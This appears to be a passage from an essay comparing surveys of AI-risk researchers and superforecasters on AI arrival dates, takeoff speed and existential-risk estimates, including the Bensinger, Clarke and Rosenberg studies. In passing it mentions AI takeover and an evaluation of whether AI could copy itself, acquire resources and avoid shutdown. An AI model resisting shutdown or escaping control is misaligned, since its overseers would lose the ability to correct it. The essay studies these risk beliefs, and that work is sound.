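Surveys could show whether people's views on dates, takeoff speed and risk are correlated, but few surveys have covered all three. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions in May 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical safety research. The second was how likely this was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

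He didn't ask about dates or takeoff, but comparing the answers to his two questions gives some indication of how much people expected preparation to help. For the first, he asked people to imagine a similar world that had made a huge research effort, such as ten thousand well-organised researchers working for 200 years before advanced AI arrived. Their answers estimated the loss that such an effort would prevent. The median was about two thirds of the median risk in the second question.

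This comparison is rough. Some respondents thought better research might prevent other kinds of disaster too, so they gave a higher answer to the first question than to the second. Two million person-years is also far more preparation than anyone could expect from a few decades' delay. Still, most of these respondents evidently didn't think alignment was beyond the reach of research. One who doubted that research would be enough answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that people would need to make a major effort on much more than technical work.

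Answers varied widely. One person answered 98% and 96% to the two questions. Another answered about 2% to both and said this was not because of doubt that AI would arrive, which they thought 94% likely. Doubt about arrival therefore explains almost none of the gap between these two people.

The survey also tested Bensinger's 2017 claim that at least 80% of safety researchers put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Among respondents from the organisations he had named, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought that opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his original claim.

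*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) polled 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The survey's question covered more causes than either of Bensinger's, so we would expect higher answers, but the median was lower. Because two surveys less than a year apart gave medians of 10% and 30%, small changes over time in the field's average opinion don't mean much.

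The clearest figure linking dates to risk comes from a survey of attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential risk. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median year for a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

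People who expected AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was −0.25, so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to slightly above zero.

Even a weak correlation is interesting, because the dated-risk formula alone would produce almost none. Every respondent's 50% year fell between 2027 and 2045, so nearly all of them presumably expected AI to arrive well before 2100. If the dates affected the estimates, they probably did so by changing the conditional risk, for instance because earlier dates leave less time to prepare. But the dates were so close together that the survey could hardly have detected even a large effect. Half of them fell between 2031 and 2036, and comparing people who expected AI in 2033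 with people who expected it in 2090 might give a very different result.

The organisers did not ask about takeoff. They also invited people who already thought existential risk deserved their attention, and one critic complained that most participants came from a single cluster of opinion within the field.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ between surveys. The 2026 definition includes manual jobs, and some respondents said this made their dates a few years later. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined human-level AI as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. An AI might meet that definition years before it could do manual jobs such as cutting hair, so we can't combine dates from one survey with risks from another.

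No survey seems to have published a correlation between takeoff speed and risk. The closest evidence is *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022), which informally checked a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom don't work on safety. Heninger saw no correlation between the dates respondents gave for human-level AI and the chance they gave to AI vastly smarter than people within two years of it. He also saw none between those dates and the chance they gave to extinction from losing control of AI. He did not compare takeoff with extinction.

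Across the whole period, people in the AI safety field have come to expect earlier arrival dates and a more gradual takeoff, while their risk estimates have stayed the same or risen. Earlier dates alone could explain some of that rise, because they raise the risk by 2100 even for someone who has not changed their mind about how dangerous AI is.

### A long argument between two groups

The most detailed study of the disagreement, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned group were all experts on AI risk or related subjects, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another.

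The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A catastrophe here meant extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, so these figures leave out takeovers that most people survive.

The two groups gave similar probabilities that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, would arrive by 2100. The medians were 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its arrival probability gives a conditional risk of about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Exchanging the arrival probabilities would barely change either group's risk estimate.

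The researchers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that robots would develop slowly. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely, and gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

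This fits Cotra's argument that disagreements about AI risk are still mostly disagreements about timelines. On this reading, people used to argue about when human-level AI would arrive, and now they argue about takeoff speed, or how long that AI would take to transform the world. But such a transformation wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, and some participants did not consider it bad for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world.

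The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

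The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group places most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics place most of it afterwards, so a question that stops in 2100 makes the two groups look further apart than they are. This is good evidence that timing affects estimates of risk by a fixed date. It doesn't show that the groups agree about long-run extinction, because the longer list also includes outcomes such as human misuse that leaves most people alive but miserable.

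Near-term events explained very little of the disagreement. The question that would most narrow the gap between the groups was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

The state of alignment research mattered much more to the concerned group. If most careful thinkers agreed by 2030 that someone had found a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, though they gave such agreement only a 5% chance. The sceptics thought it equally likely but wouldn't change their estimates.

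Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which would be close to a takeoff, though a little slower than the growth in Christiano's test. The concerned group's median estimate was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the two groups' estimates. When the 22 participants considered what such growth would imply, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some of those who expected it to lower the risk reasoned that an AI useful enough to produce so much growth would have to be fairly controllable.

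This is probably the best direct evidence on how people connect rapid change with danger, and it is surprisingly mixed. But economic growth is a poor measure of the takeoff Bostrom feared, because an AI that took over within days might never affect the growth figures.

### Beliefs that move together

Dates and takeoff speeds may also affect each other. Christiano thinks an early arrival makes a fast takeoff less likely, which is roughly what Sandberg and Shulman argued in 2010. But one reply to Christiano argues that people who start to expect AI sooner should also expect a faster takeoff and a higher risk. If AI reaches human level sooner than expected because it is improving so quickly, the same pace might soon take it well past that level. If the reply is right, people who now expect AI sooner should have become more worried because of both the earlier date and the faster takeoff, which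 might hide any reassurance they got from gradual progress.

Heninger suggests that people may instead start with a general sense of how doomed we are and use it to answer every specific question. He got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current policies were more opposed to deliberately cooling the planet, though he would have expected them to be more willing to consider it.

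Heninger lists nine questions about AI that a person's optimism or pessimism might influence. They include when AI will arrive, how sharp takeoff will be, and how hard it is to teach values to an AI or design good regulations. Some of the answers should be related, but there is no obvious reason why someone who expects AI early should also think that regulations are hard to write. If pessimists gave the gloomy answer to all nine, we might suspect that their mood had partly influenced their answers.

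He acknowledged that he had no good evidence that this was happening, and his check of the machine-learning survey went against it. The weak correlation in the 2026 survey also counts somewhat against a strong version of his idea, at least for dates and risk. Testing it properly would require asking safety researchers many such questions at once.

General assumptions about the world could have the same effect, even without a pessimistic mood. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. Any of these differences could affect someone's beliefs about dates, takeoff and risk.

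Suppose half of all researchers think the world can change abruptly. Of these, 80% expect a fast takeoff and 80% expect a high risk. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that the two beliefs are unrelated within each half. A survey of all the researchers would still find that 68% of those who expect a fast takeoff also expect a high risk, compared with 32% of the rest. Expectations about takeoff speed would appear to have a large effect on risk estimates even though they had none.

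The average estimate can also change because new people join the field, even if no one changes their mind. Most of the people who took AI risk seriously in 2010 had been persuaded by arguments that featured a fast takeoff. Many others started paying attention only after they saw capable language models, and Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people now working in the field expect those models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If 20 founders put the risk at 80% and are joined by 200 newcomers who put it at 20%, the average falls from 80% to about 25%.

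Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people and asking why their estimates changed. Hardly anyone did this in the early years, but Rosenberg and colleagues did it for eight weeks in 2023. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the study. Three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.
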